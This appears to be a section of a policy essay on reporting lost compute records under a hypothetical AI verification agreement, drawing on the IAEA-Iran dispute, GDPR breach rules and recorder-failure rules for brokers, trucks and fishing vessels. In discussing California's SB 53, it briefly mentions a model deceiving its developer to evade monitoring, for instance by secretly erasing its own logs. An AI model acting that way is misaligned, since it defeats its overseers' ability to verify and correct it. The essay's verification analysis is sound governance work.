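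Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on September 9 under which Iran would report on the damaged facilities and their nuclear material "at the earliest possible time". Rauf points out that the agreement set no date. On November 7 the IAEA reminded Iran that the safeguards agreement itself required the report without delay. Five days later the IAEA told its board that it had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the uranium at the damaged sites, meaning it no longer had an unbroken record of where the material was. On November 20 the board asked for regular reports on the stockpile, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

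By late February 2026, inspectors had visited 12 of Iran's 13 undamaged facilities at least once. The exception was a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material. Iran had still provided no declarations, reports or access for any of the damaged facilities, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026).

In a letter of January 29, 2026, the IAEA warned that without reports and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material. Iran replied on February 2 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Four days later the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly moving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to check the inventory there, and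 Iran again called normal safeguards untenable.

On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all inspections for a second time. By June the agency could not provide any information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile, according to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The second round of attacks made the missing report harder to replace. A description of Iran's sites in autumn 2025 would at least have given inspectors a baseline for working out what the later strikes changed.

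The IAEA sent its latest report to member states confidentially on November 13, 2026, 17 months after the first attacks. The agency called the lack of information about Iran's sites and material "a matter of proliferation concern", according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran again refused to discuss inspections while under threat of attack, but reaffirmed that it would resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. The IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnel network, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). As of November 19, Iran had not said what happened to the highly enriched uranium, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

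### Who should bear the consequences

Iran argues that those who caused the loss should bear its consequences. In June 2026 the Pakistani newspaper Dawn quoted Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, as objecting that the IAEA wanted Iran to bear the consequences of "the insecurity created by the aggressors". Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports that Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said in November that blaming Iran for the disruption reversed cause and effect. Iran has also argued that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime.

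The IAEA replies that the duty continues regardless of who caused the loss. On February 3, 2026, Grossi wrote to Iran that the cooperation its agreement required could not depend on the removal of perceived threats. But the IAEA has acknowledged that, because of the attacks, both sides need to work out new arrangements, and it has repeatedly offered to discuss how Iran could report and how inspectors could safely enter the sites.

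The text of paragraph 68 seems to support the IAEA. It bases the duty to report on a possible loss and does not mention fault. It applies to unusual incidents, and the bombing of an enrichment plant is one. International law can excuse a state when an outside force makes an obligation materially impossible to meet, and Iran's language comes close to that standard. But that excuse would cover only what is impossible. Even if inspectors may be unable to enter a collapsed tunnel full of unexploded bombs, Iran can still report what it knows and what it doesn't.

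Iran's better argument is that reporting where its surviving uranium is could be dangerous, because the states that bombed Iran want that information and could use it to choose targets. Iran raised the confidentiality of the IAEA's work in a letter in late 2026, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear program. The IAEA must protect what states report, but this reassures Iran only if it believes the IAEA can. Iran could have reduced the risk by reporting only, for example, the buildings and low-enriched uranium that the strikes had clearly destroyed. Fear of another attack is a weaker explanation for its refusal to report even that.

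The argument over costs has more merit than the argument over reporting. Somebody has to pay for clearing rubble, finding cylinders and measuring contaminated material, and paragraph 68 does not specify who. An AI agreement could separate the two questions by always requiring the operator to report a loss promptly, but making an outsider who caused the loss, for instance by hacking the storage system, pay for the extra inspections. The payment rule would be hard to enforce between rival governments, especially since the origin of a cyberattack is often disputed.

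The board has had little power to make Iran send the report. On September 9, 2026, it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia and China voted against and can veto Council action, so further action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States and China, whose agreement on AI would matter most, could each veto Council action against themselves.

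The vote is also limited evidence of the consequences of not sending a special report. Its sponsors described it as a procedural step that had to follow the June 2025 finding, according to the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The board made that finding the day before the attacks began, when there was no special report to send. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) likewise attributes the referral to the long investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. However, the sponsors also complained at length about Iran's silence since the attacks.

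### What silence is worth after an attack

Satellites photographed the damage to Iran's nuclear sites, but the strikes may not explain every missing cylinder. They could have destroyed some cylinders and buried others, and Iran could have moved the rest beforehand. Similarly, the data center fire in Daejeon was obvious, but a dishonest operator could blame such a fire for the loss of records that it had deleted a month earlier.

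The threat of further attacks also makes silence weaker evidence of diversion. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a state that has diverted uranium stays silent 95% of the time. In peacetime, an innocent state might stay silent 5% of the time, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 19. Under threat of bombing, an innocent state might stay silent 80% of the time, which reduces the ratio to about 1.2. If inspectors had put the chance of a diversion at 10% before the silence, it would rise to about 68% in peacetime but only to about 12% under threat. Whatever the exact percentages, the ratio must fall if innocent states have a strong reason to keep quiet.

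On this view, Iran's silence is fairly weak evidence that it diverted the uranium. That does not help the IAEA much, because its job is to provide assurance that nobody has diverted any, and it has lost that assurance whatever Iran's motive is. In the reports that the board has released, the IAEA describes what it cannot verify but does not conclude that Iran diverted anything.

An AI verifier would often be in the same position. If a flood destroyed a month of logs, the verifier might be unable to account for that month's chip-hours, even with no reason to suspect the operator. It could reasonably ask for extra checks, such as access to power records or copies of recent checkpoints, without accusing anyone. An agreement should treat checks and penalties separately, basing the checks on how much work the lost records covered and any penalty on the evidence of cheating.

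The IAEA's use of satellite images shows the limits of indirect checks. The vehicles seen at Isfahan justified a request for access, but the IAEA could not tell from the images what was happening at the sites. Power measurements are similarly limited, since they can show that chips were busy but not whether the chips were training a forbidden model.

### Why lost logs are different

An innocent operator that lost logs to an ordinary fault, such as a failed disk, would rarely have reasons for silence like Iran's, because reporting the loss would not invite an air strike. Inspectors could therefore draw a stronger conclusion from an operator's silence than they can from Iran's. The exception is an operator under cyberattack, which might hesitate to announce that its logging was down while the attackers were still inside its network. Letting it report confidentially to the verifier, with a delay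 before other governments learned of the report, might solve this.

Iran's case is also a single, very large loss, which the IAEA's board has discussed for well over a year. But a large data center might lose records every week. Foreign ministers could not negotiate over each loss, so most reports would have to be short, standardized and largely automatic.

Missing uranium can also be physically searched for, unlike a deleted log. If Iran let inspectors return, they could look for the cylinders and compare them with the IAEA's records from before the attacks, which include a count of tagged containers. A delay in reporting matters more for compute records, because the error messages, surviving copies and staff memories that could explain a loss may soon disappear. But the missing uranium could still be made into a bomb years from now, while a lost log is not dangerous in itself.

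## Breach-notification law and AI incident reporting

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, normally gives an organization 72 hours to tell a regulator that it has lost or exposed personal data. The IAEA's rule on special reports has no numerical deadline. The GDPR duty covers accidents as well as attacks. But it is meant to protect the people described in the data, not anyone who might need the data as evidence, which limits how much of the duty an AI agreement could copy.

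### When a lost log is a breach

In *Personal data breaches*, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, defines a breach to include accidental destruction and loss. Regulators call this an "availability breach", according to ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment*. A script that deletes the wrong folder can cause one, even with no intruder involved.

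The lost data must be personal, meaning they relate to an identifiable person. Sign-in records like those Microsoft lost in 2024 qualify, as do captured traffic containing customers' prompts and scheduler logs that name the engineer who started each job. A log of chip temperatures and machine numbers doesn't qualify, even if it is the only evidence of what a cluster was doing.

Even a genuine breach doesn't have to be reported under Article 33 of the GDPR if it is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people's rights and freedoms. A hospital that loses its patients' records has to notify the regulator because patients could receive the wrong treatment. An AI company that loses a year of scheduler logs probably doesn't, because the loss hardly affects the engineers named in them. Companies could therefore lose the compute records that matter most in an inspection without having to report it under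 the GDPR.

If an organization quickly restores destroyed data from a backup, people usually suffer no harm and the organization doesn't have to notify the regulator. An AI agreement could adopt a similar rule, because a restored record that matches its hash is as good as the original. The verifier would still want to know about repeated restorations, which might indicate a failing storage system.

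The GDPR also bars operators from keeping personal data longer than they need it, so European countries that joined an AI agreement would probably have to write its retention periods into law. Otherwise an operator could defend an early deletion as good privacy practice.

### When the 72 hours start

The notification period starts when the controller (the organization that decides why and how to use the data) becomes aware of the breach. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), a controller is aware when it has a reasonable degree of certainty that an incident has compromised personal data. If someone loses an unencrypted USB stick, the controller is aware once it realizes the stick is gone, even though it may never learn whether a stranger read the files.

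A controller that receives a vague warning may first investigate briefly to find out whether a breach happened, but it may not delay the notice until it understands the consequences. The law firm Wyrick warns in *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* that companies probably can't gain time by waiting for a full risk assessment.

A Twitter case shows how much can depend on the starting date. In December 2018 an outsider reported a bug in the company's Android app that had made some users' private posts public. Lawyers at the American parent company recognized a possible data protection problem by January 3, 2019. Because staff missed a step in their procedure, the Irish subsidiary legally responsible for the data did not hear of the bug until January 7. It notified Ireland's Data Protection Commission the next day. The regulator decided the subsidiary should have known by January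 3 at the latest, and in December 2020 fined it €450,000 for late notice and inadequate documentation.

Awareness includes what an organization would have known if its own procedures had worked. This is a sensible standard for compute records because operators rarely read their logs. If a storage system raised an alert on Monday and nobody opened it until Friday, the notification period would start on Monday or soon afterwards. The standard would not help against an operator that had switched off the alerts, so an agreement would also need to require regular checks of stored files.

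Cloud computing can add a second delay. A company that handles data on a controller's behalf, called a processor, must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay", and the controller's 72 hours normally start only then. If a cloud provider took five days to tell its customer and the customer took three more, the regulator would learn of the breach after eight days. An AI agreement could avoid this by requiring whoever holds the records to report directly to the verifier.

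Article 33 also allows a controller to send information in phases when it doesn't have everything at once. A controller that gives notice after 72 hours must explain the delay. Phased reporting seems especially useful for AI data centers because 72 hours may be too long to wait. On the earlier calculation, a site with 50,000 chips could finish a forbidden run in 2.4 days, or about 58 hours. An operator could report within a few hours that logging had failed on certain machines, send the list of missing hashes a day later, and explain the cause once its engineers found it.

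### The register of unreported breaches

A controller must document every breach, including those it doesn't report. The record covers the facts of the breach, its effects and the controller's response, and the regulator can use it to check whether the controller was right not to report.

The register resembles the operating records that nuclear plants keep about small losses. Its weakness is that the controller keeps it, so a dishonest operator asked about a missing file could write an entry that afternoon and date it to last March. Cryptographic commitments would prevent this with little extra work. The operator would send the verifier a hash of the whole register every night, and if the operator later added an entry to the March version, that version would no longer match its hash. The hash would prove only when the operator wrote the entry, not that the entry was true.

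A register also creates a case between a reported loss and a discovered gap, in which inspectors find a missing record that the operator had listed as lost in a hashed register but not reported. The operator had documented the loss but waited to see whether anyone would ask about it. An agreement could avoid arguments about such cases by requiring the operator to send the list of missing hashes with the nightly hash, so that every registered loss is also reported.

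### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the notification rules as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The Council of the EU, in which the member states' governments negotiate, has since worked on its own version. A compromise text in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), from June, would change the duty as follows:

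| | GDPR now | Council text of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which breaches go to the regulator | All, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Only those likely to cause a high risk |
| Deadline after awareness | 72 hours | 96 hours |
| Where the notice goes | The national regulator | A national entry point shared with other incident reports |
| Internal documentation | Every breach | Every breach |

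Extending the deadline from 72 to 96 hours would matter mostly at weekends. A company that discovers a breach at 5 p.m. on a Friday now has until 5 p.m. on Monday, which includes only one working day, while a 96-hour deadline would include two.

The higher threshold is the bigger change. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *What changes does the Digital Omnibus make to the EU GDPR*, describes the overall effect as a "significant liberalisation" intended to reduce the work of companies and regulators. In *Digital Omnibus*, the regulators (the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor) support both the threshold and the deadline, and expect them to save a lot of administrative work without weakening people's protection. Their support carries some weight because they strongly oppose the Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data.

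Lawyers have expressed milder doubts. King & Spalding, another law firm, rates the breach changes as good in *The Digital Omnibus proposal* but asks whether they were necessary. The German privacy blog datenschutz notizen, in *Finally here the Digital Omnibus proposal and practical implications for organisations*, points out that the default would change. A controller must now notify unless it can show that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal, it would have to notify only if a high risk was likely.

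That change of default would be a serious mistake in an AI agreement. An operator that has lost a log often can't say what was in it, so it can't show whether the loss was harmless or serious. The present GDPR default would require it to report the loss, while the proposed one would allow it to stay silent. A high threshold would also hide faults that spread across sites. If one faulty update destroyed a few hundred records at each of 40 data centers, every operator might reasonably consider its own loss minor, and the verifier would never learn that the losses had the same cause.

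The regulators' argument for the higher threshold is also weaker for compute records. Breach notices take time to read because each describes a different event and its effects on people, whereas a computer can count missing hashes and group them by time and machine. A verifier could therefore accept reports of trivial losses that a privacy regulator would rather not receive.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council's June text came off the agenda after Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The governments agreed on their negotiating position on October 21. It keeps the 96-hour deadline and revises which breaches companies must notify, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). Talks with the European Parliament can begin once its members agree on a position, The Brussels Times' *New EU data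 rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports. That may take a while, because the privacy group noyb counted more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy in *Ranking*. On November 17, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

The governments also rejected the Commission's idea of a single EU-wide portal for incident reports, preferring a separate entry point in each country (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). If close allies won't send their companies' reports to a shared portal, rival states will probably want reports about AI data centers to go through their own officials first, which would delay them.

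### What happens in practice

Data-breach notices in Europe show that a reporting duty can bring in large numbers of reports of innocent accidents. The law firm DLA Piper, which collects national figures every year, counted an average of 363 notices a day to European regulators in the year to January 2025. In Britain, which kept the GDPR's notification rule after leaving the EU, reports of ordinary mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong person, regularly outnumber reports of cyberattacks.

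These counts can't show how well organizations comply, because nobody knows how many breaches go unreported. An increase could mean more breaches or more honest reporting. There also seems to be no comparable Europe-wide figure for the share of notices that arrive late.

Some organizations report too much. In September 2018, a few months after the GDPR took effect, a deputy head of Britain's data protection regulator said its breach line was receiving about 500 calls a week. In roughly a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach did not need reporting. That third may be too high for a settled system, since companies were presumably at their most nervous in the law's first months.

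The best evidence of under-reporting comes from the stock market. In *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) compared attacks that American companies disclosed with attacks they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month a withheld attack was discovered, compared with about 0.7% for disclosed attacks. These companies had more freedom to stay silent than the GDPR allows.

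The study suggests that managers withheld the more severe attacks, which would have hurt the share price anyway, so the difference may not be a penalty for silence. It also estimates that managers disclosed an attack only when investors already thought one was about 40% likely. If operators of AI data centers behaved the same way, many of their reports would concern losses that inspectors were about to find. A report would then be much weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, unless the operator sent it before learning which records the verifier would sample.

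An AI verifier could measure under-reporting much better than a privacy regulator can. Suppose an operator holds 100 million records and has reported 90,000 of them lost. Over a year, the verifier checks one million of the others at random and finds 100 missing. That rate of one in 10,000 suggests about 10,000 unreported losses, so the operator has reported roughly 90% of what it lost. Privacy regulators can't do this calculation because they have no list of the data that should exist.

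Regulators sometimes fine companies for reporting a breach late or not at all. The Dutch regulator fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late in 2019, after criminals had obtained the data of more than 4,000 hotel guests. The EDPB's *Cybersecurity and data breach* lists a Polish fine on a telecom operator that failed to report a breach. The GDPR allows fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating the notification rules. Individual fines don't show how likely a company is to be caught, so they are weak evidence of how strongly the threat of a fine deters silence.

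### Would AI incident laws cover a lost log?

Several newer laws require AI companies to report incidents, but an ordinary loss of compute records would rarely fall under any of them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The definition covers four kinds of event, including tampering with or stealing a model's weights if this results in death or injury, loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. None of the four covers a failed disk or a deleted training log.

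The fourth kind comes closer. It covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that secretly erased its own activity logs might qualify. An engineer who erased the same logs, whether by mistake or to hide a training run, would not have to report it, because the duty depends on what the model did.

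New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered critical failures of technical or administrative controls that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Losing all logging during a dangerous experiment could perhaps have met that test. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, so an ordinary lost log is unlikely to count.

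Illinois's SB 315 is similar and probably leads to the same answer. It also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor who asked for a missing record could discover a gap that the developer never had to report, but only if the audit covered that record.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A loss of personal data might occasionally qualify as such a violation. The general deadline is 15 days, with shorter ones for deaths and the most widespread incidents. The article would not usually cover a data center training an unreleased model. According to the European Parliament's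 *AI Act* (2026), Parliament approved measures in June 2026 that simplify the Act but keep its main provisions.

The EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. Losing them early could violate that requirement without being a serious incident under Article 73, in which case the provider would have no duty to report the loss.

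All four laws require reports of harm or danger. A missing log causes neither by itself, but it makes it harder to show that nothing dangerous happened. Extending these laws to compute records would require a different trigger, such as the failure of a required recorder, a trigger that some older rules for brokers and trucks already use.

Article 73 has one provision worth copying. A provider may not alter the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A similar rule could require an operator that lost compute records to leave the failed disk, the faulty script and the administrators' command logs untouched until it had notified the verifier. If it needed to replace the disk at once to keep other services running, it could keep the old one in a sealed bag.

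### Without a regulator

States could adopt the GDPR's phased reports fairly easily, because a first notice commits the operator to very little. They could also agree on a standard form. The EDPB has drafted a common template with predefined fields. Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts common data breach notification template for GDPR compliance* reports that the public could comment on it until August 2026. A form for compute records could be shorter, with fields for the missing hashes, the time of discovery, the suspected cause and any surviving copies.

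The GDPR's risk threshold would not work for a verifier monitoring a rival government. The GDPR can let a company judge how serious its own breach is because a regulator may later demand the register, question the staff and overrule the company. A verifier has no such authority over a rival government, which would insist that a loss was unimportant. Counting missing hashes leaves less to argue about, as does requiring the operator to report every loss and using the error budget only to decide which losses lead to an inquiry.

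Deciding when an operator became aware of a loss is also harder between states. The Irish regulator could reconstruct Twitter's timeline because the company had to answer its questions. A verifier that can't compel answers would need evidence it already held, such as hashes of the storage system's alerts.

Fines depend even more on having authority over whoever must report. A government could fine a private operator on its territory under domestic law, as American nuclear rules already allow. It would have little reason to if its own officials had ordered the operator not to report, and it would not fine its own military.

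An agreement could impose a consequence for late reports without involving a court, such as automatically doubling the random checks at the site for 90 days, from 10,000 a day to 20,000. If one record in a million was missing and unreported, this would raise the chance of finding at least one such gap from about 59% to about 83%. The extra checks would inconvenience an honest operator but pose a greater risk to one hiding deliberate deletions. The verifier could draw the extra samples itself, but the state would still have to let the operator answer them.

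## Rules for when a required recorder fails: brokers, trucks and fishing vessels

Unlike the AI incident laws, older rules for stockbrokers, truck operators and fishing vessels treat a missing log as an incident in itself, because regulators in all three trades depend on records that the regulated parties make about themselves. These rules specify what a party must do when recording stops, but they differ a good deal in who must be told and how long work may continue.

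### Brokers: notice the same day

American brokers must keep ledgers of their trades, cash and customers' accounts. If a broker fails to make these records or keep them current, Rule 17a-11(c) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires it to notify the SEC and its other regulators the same day and name the affected records. Within 48 hours of that notice, it must report what it has done or is doing to fix the problem. FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, reproduces the rule in *SEA Rule 17a-11 and Related Interpretations* (2025).

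A broker's deadline for reporting a recordkeeping failure appears to run from the failure, not its discovery. According to a FINRA notice on changes made in 1993, brokers previously had to give notice "immediately" and must now do so on the day of the event. A broker that overlooks a failure for a month would therefore be late before it knew. But for weaknesses in its financial controls, a broker has 24 hours from discovery. A deadline that ran from the failure would make many honest operators of AI data centers late, so an agreement would do better to start the deadline at discovery and rely on regular checks of stored records to find failures.

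The rule's tolerance comes from the definition of "current", which FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-3 and Related Interpretations* (2026) gives for each type of record. It has no percentage allowance for missing records. Brokers should write order tickets at the time of the transaction and enter trades in their books by the next business day, but they have ten business days after the end of an accounting period to draw up the trial balance. An AI agreement would need similar due times so that inspectors could tell when to count a late entry as missing. When Microsoft's logging agents stalled in 2024, for example, some entries arrived late and others were lost.

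Rule 17a-11 also requires some early warnings. A broker must give notice within 24 hours if its capital falls below 120% of the required minimum. Similarly, an operator that normally keeps three copies of each record could have to report when only one is left.

Another trigger in the rule closely resembles an error budget. Certain derivatives dealers forecast how much they could lose in a day. If their losses exceed the forecast on more than three days in a 250-business-day period, they must notify the SEC of the fourth such day and each one after it. If losses should exceed the forecast on 1% of days, a common standard, a dealer with a perfectly accurate model should expect 2.5 such days per period and, if the days are independent, has about a 24% chance of reaching four. Honest dealers will therefore send these notices fairly often, which is acceptable because a notice only prompts the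 regulator to look more closely.

### Keeping the records afterwards

Rule 17a-4 governs how long brokers must preserve records. They must keep the most important ledgers for at least six years, the first two in an easily accessible place, according to FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations*. The traditional method for electronic records was storage that nobody can overwrite or erase. In 2022 the SEC added an alternative, an audit trail from which the broker can recreate an original record if someone alters or deletes it. The adopting release in the Federal Register (2022) also deals with verification and with backup or redundant systems.

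An audit trail would suit compute records that change often, such as a scheduler's list of running jobs. Commitments would show that a file had changed, but only the audit trail could restore the earlier version.

The same-day notice covers the records that Rule 17a-3 requires brokers to make and keep current, but it does not clearly cover an archived record that a broker made properly and destroyed two years later. One firm accidentally deleted about 14,000 customer records while changing its business, and agreed to a censure and a $30,000 fine. Commenting on the case in *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Failing to Preserve Required Records*, the lawyer Barrentine advises firms in this position to consider whether they must give same-day notice and whether to report the loss voluntarily. An AI agreement should remove this uncertainty by applying the same reporting duty to records that an operator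 never made and records that it later lost.

A much larger loss shows what can happen without a clear deadline. In June 2019, employees of JPMorgan's brokerage business were trying to fix a project for deleting old files, and ran deletion tasks on emails from early 2018. They believed the archiving company's settings protected any email less than three years old. The company had given written assurances of this, according to JD Supra, but had not applied the setting to the retail bank's email domain. The tasks permanently deleted about 47 million emails.

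JPMorgan discovered the loss in October 2019, when staff collecting documents for legal cases found that emails were missing. It told the SEC in January 2020. Investigators in at least 12 inquiries had asked for emails that no longer existed. The SEC ran eight of the inquiries, and the firm told only one of those eight teams that its documents were incomplete, according to NBC Chicago. In its order, the SEC called the effect on the investigations "unknown – and unknowable". The firm paid $4 million in 2023.

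NYU's SEED database of enforcement cases lists this one as self-reported, which seems generous, because the firm told the SEC about three months after finding the loss and most of the investigators who needed the emails did not hear about it from the firm. Under an AI agreement, a report to one office should count only if that office passes it to every inspector with an open request. Sending the list of missing hashes to a shared register would do this automatically.

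The fines are a poor guide to the penalty for each lost record. JPMorgan paid about nine cents per email and Barrentine's firm about $2 per record, although it was the emails that investigators had asked for. JPMorgan had also paid earlier penalties for failing to preserve messages, so its fine may not reflect this loss alone.

### Two brokers that blamed malicious software

In November 2023, ransomware locked the systems of ICBC Financial Services, the American brokerage arm of a large Chinese bank. The firm's books were not current again until March 1, 2024. The SEC censured the firm but did not fine it, citing its prompt repairs and cooperation, according to Legal Dive. The SEC found violations of the rules on keeping current books and sending customers confirmations, Tech Monitor reports, but not of the notice rule. The firm may have given notice on time, but the absence of that violation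 doesn't prove it.

During the outage, staff entered some bond trades in an offline spreadsheet and later recreated missing share trades, according to BTW Media's account of the SEC's order. The books were still incomplete for a time, so the firm had to estimate how much money to set aside for customers. Even an honest substitute record can therefore be too incomplete for the calculation that depends on it. Compute accounting would have the same problem if an operator recorded which jobs it had run but not how many chips each had used.

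The ransomware became public knowledge within a day or so because it disrupted trading in US government bonds. A claim of malicious software is much harder to check if nobody outside the firm noticed anything. The SEC accused Harrison Securities, a small New York broker, of failing to give notice that its books were not current in 2001 and 2002. The firm replied that its books were accurate, so it had nothing to report. At a hearing described by the SEC (2004), its technology director testified about removing viruses from the chief executive's laptop, and the SEC's lawyers called the former office manager of the firm's landlord to rebut this. The hearing lasted eight days, and SEC examiners had earlier spent two months in the firm's office. If the firm had reported the problem on the day the laptop failed, someone could have examined the laptop.

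### Trucks: eight days and a paper log

American truck drivers may drive only a limited number of hours before resting. Most record their hours with an electronic logging device connected to the engine. If the device malfunctions, the driver may keep working but must notify the trucking company in writing within 24 hours. The driver must also reconstruct the record for the current day and the previous seven days, unless a copy survives, and keep a manual log until the device works again. Section 395.34 of the federal trucking rules, reproduced in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *§395.34 ELD malfunctions and data diagnostic events* (2026), sets out these duties.

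The company has eight days to repair or replace the device, according to the FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucking. If it needs longer, it must ask the agency within five days of the malfunction, according to J. J. Keller Compliance Network, so the request is due before the repair period ends.

The driver notifies the company, not the government, so an inspector may learn of the malfunction only by stopping the truck and asking for the log. This works for trucks because one truck with a broken device can't do much harm in eight days, and because both the company and the driver can be penalized. Under the same rule, an AI operator would in effect be notifying itself.

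Eight days would also be far too long for a large data center. One with 50,000 chips could use 9.6 million chip-hours in that time, more than three times the 2.88 million in the earlier example of a forbidden training run. An agreement could instead limit how many chip-hours an operator may run with a broken recorder. A limit of 288,000, a tenth of the forbidden run, would let an operator run 2,000 chips for six days or 50,000 chips for less than six hours.

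The trucking rules are more relaxed about minor faults. According to FMCSA (2022), the extra reporting duties do not apply if a fault does not affect the recording of hours and the device clears it by itself, although companies should keep watching for such faults. The device also raises an alert about unidentified drivers only when it has recorded more than 30 minutes of such driving within 24 hours, so a mechanic can briefly move a truck around a yard without triggering one.

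A data center could apply the same kind of allowance to work that its scheduler can't attribute to any job. But it shouldn't copy the 30-minute figure, because 30 minutes a day on each of 10,000 chips comes to 5,000 chip-hours a day, or 150,000 in a month, and chip-hours from different machines can be combined into one large computation. The allowance is harmless for trucks because half-hours from different trucks don't add up to fatigue in any one driver.

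The manual log is the weakest part of the arrangement, because a driver reconstructing earlier days from memory can make mistakes or lie. Preventing false paper logs was one reason for requiring electronic devices. But a paper log commits the driver to particular times and places, which an inspector can compare with fuel receipts and toll records. An operator could similarly reconstruct lost scheduler logs from checkpoint times, customers' bills and storage activity. It should have to submit the reconstruction before it learns what other evidence the inspectors hold.

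### Fishing vessels: report by hand, then stay in port

Many fishing vessels must carry a tracker that sends their position to the authorities by satellite. Under a 2011 EU regulation, if the tracker failed at sea, the master had to report the vessel's position every four hours by other means. Once in port, the vessel could not normally leave until the tracker worked. The EU revised its fisheries control law in 2023. Other fisheries also combine manual reports with a limit on further fishing.

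This rule is stricter than the trucking rule but not harsh, because the crew can finish its trip. A similar rule could apply to jobs in a data center. If logging failed, current jobs could continue with a manual report every few hours, but no large new job could start until the verifier confirmed that logging worked. Some training runs last for months, so the agreement would also need a time limit for jobs already under way. Stopping a job at a checkpoint when it reached the limit would waste little work.

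Vessels also carry an automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts their identity and position to other ships, mainly to prevent collisions. Satellites pick up these broadcasts, so researchers can follow vessels whose reports to their own governments are private. *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) uses this data to distinguish gaps caused by deliberate switching-off from gaps with technical causes, which is much the same problem as distinguishing concealment of compute records from accidental loss.

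A vessel can disappear from AIS data while its transponder is working, because satellites pass over at intervals and signals interfere with one another in crowded waters. Welch and colleagues therefore looked for gaps of at least 12 hours that began at least 50 nautical miles from shore, in areas where satellites normally received signals well enough that they should have detected a working transponder.

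More than 55,000 suspected cases between 2017 and 2019 hid over 4.9 million hours of vessel activity, an average of roughly 90 hours per gap and up to 6% of all activity. The count excludes gaps shorter than 12 hours, so it would miss a vessel that slipped into closed waters for an afternoon.

The classification is hard to check because nobody has a complete list of the times when crews switched off their transponders, and a transponder that broke down in an area with good reception would leave the same kind of gap. The best evidence is the location of the gaps, which were concentrated near the edges of countries' exclusive fishing waters, especially disputed ones, and near places where vessels transfer their catch to cargo ships. There is no reason for equipment faults to cluster near a legal boundary. But fleets also gather in some of these places because the fishing is good, so the comparison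 has to account for the amount of fishing there.

Even a deliberate gap may have an innocent reason. Welch and colleagues also linked deliberate gaps to vessels hiding from pirates and from competitors who might follow them to a good fishing ground. An AI operator might turn off logging during a cyberattack, or for a classified job that the agreement allowed. Inspectors who proved that a gap was deliberate would still have to find out why.

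*Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) later compared satellite images with AIS data and found that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking at all. Studying gaps in records can't reveal a vessel that never broadcasts or a compute cluster that nobody has declared, so a rule on missing compute records needs a separate inventory of chips.

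### What could replace signal reception

The closest equivalent for compute records is whether entries from nearby machines were reaching the same collector at the time. Suppose that each machine sends one entry a minute. If losses are independent,

chance of missing n entries in a row = (normal loss rate)^n

With a normal loss rate of 2%, the chance that ten particular entries in a row all go missing is about one in 10^17. If a congested network is losing 80% of entries, the chance is about 11%. A ten-minute gap therefore means very little on the congested network, but at the normal loss rate it must have a specific cause, such as a crash, a bug or a deliberate shutdown.

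Power measurements could narrow down the cause by showing whether the machine was working:

| Neighbors' logs | Machine's power use | Likely explanation for its missing log |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving | Near zero | The machine crashed or was off |
| Missing | Near zero | A power cut or a wider shutdown |
| Missing | High | The collector or network failed while work continued |
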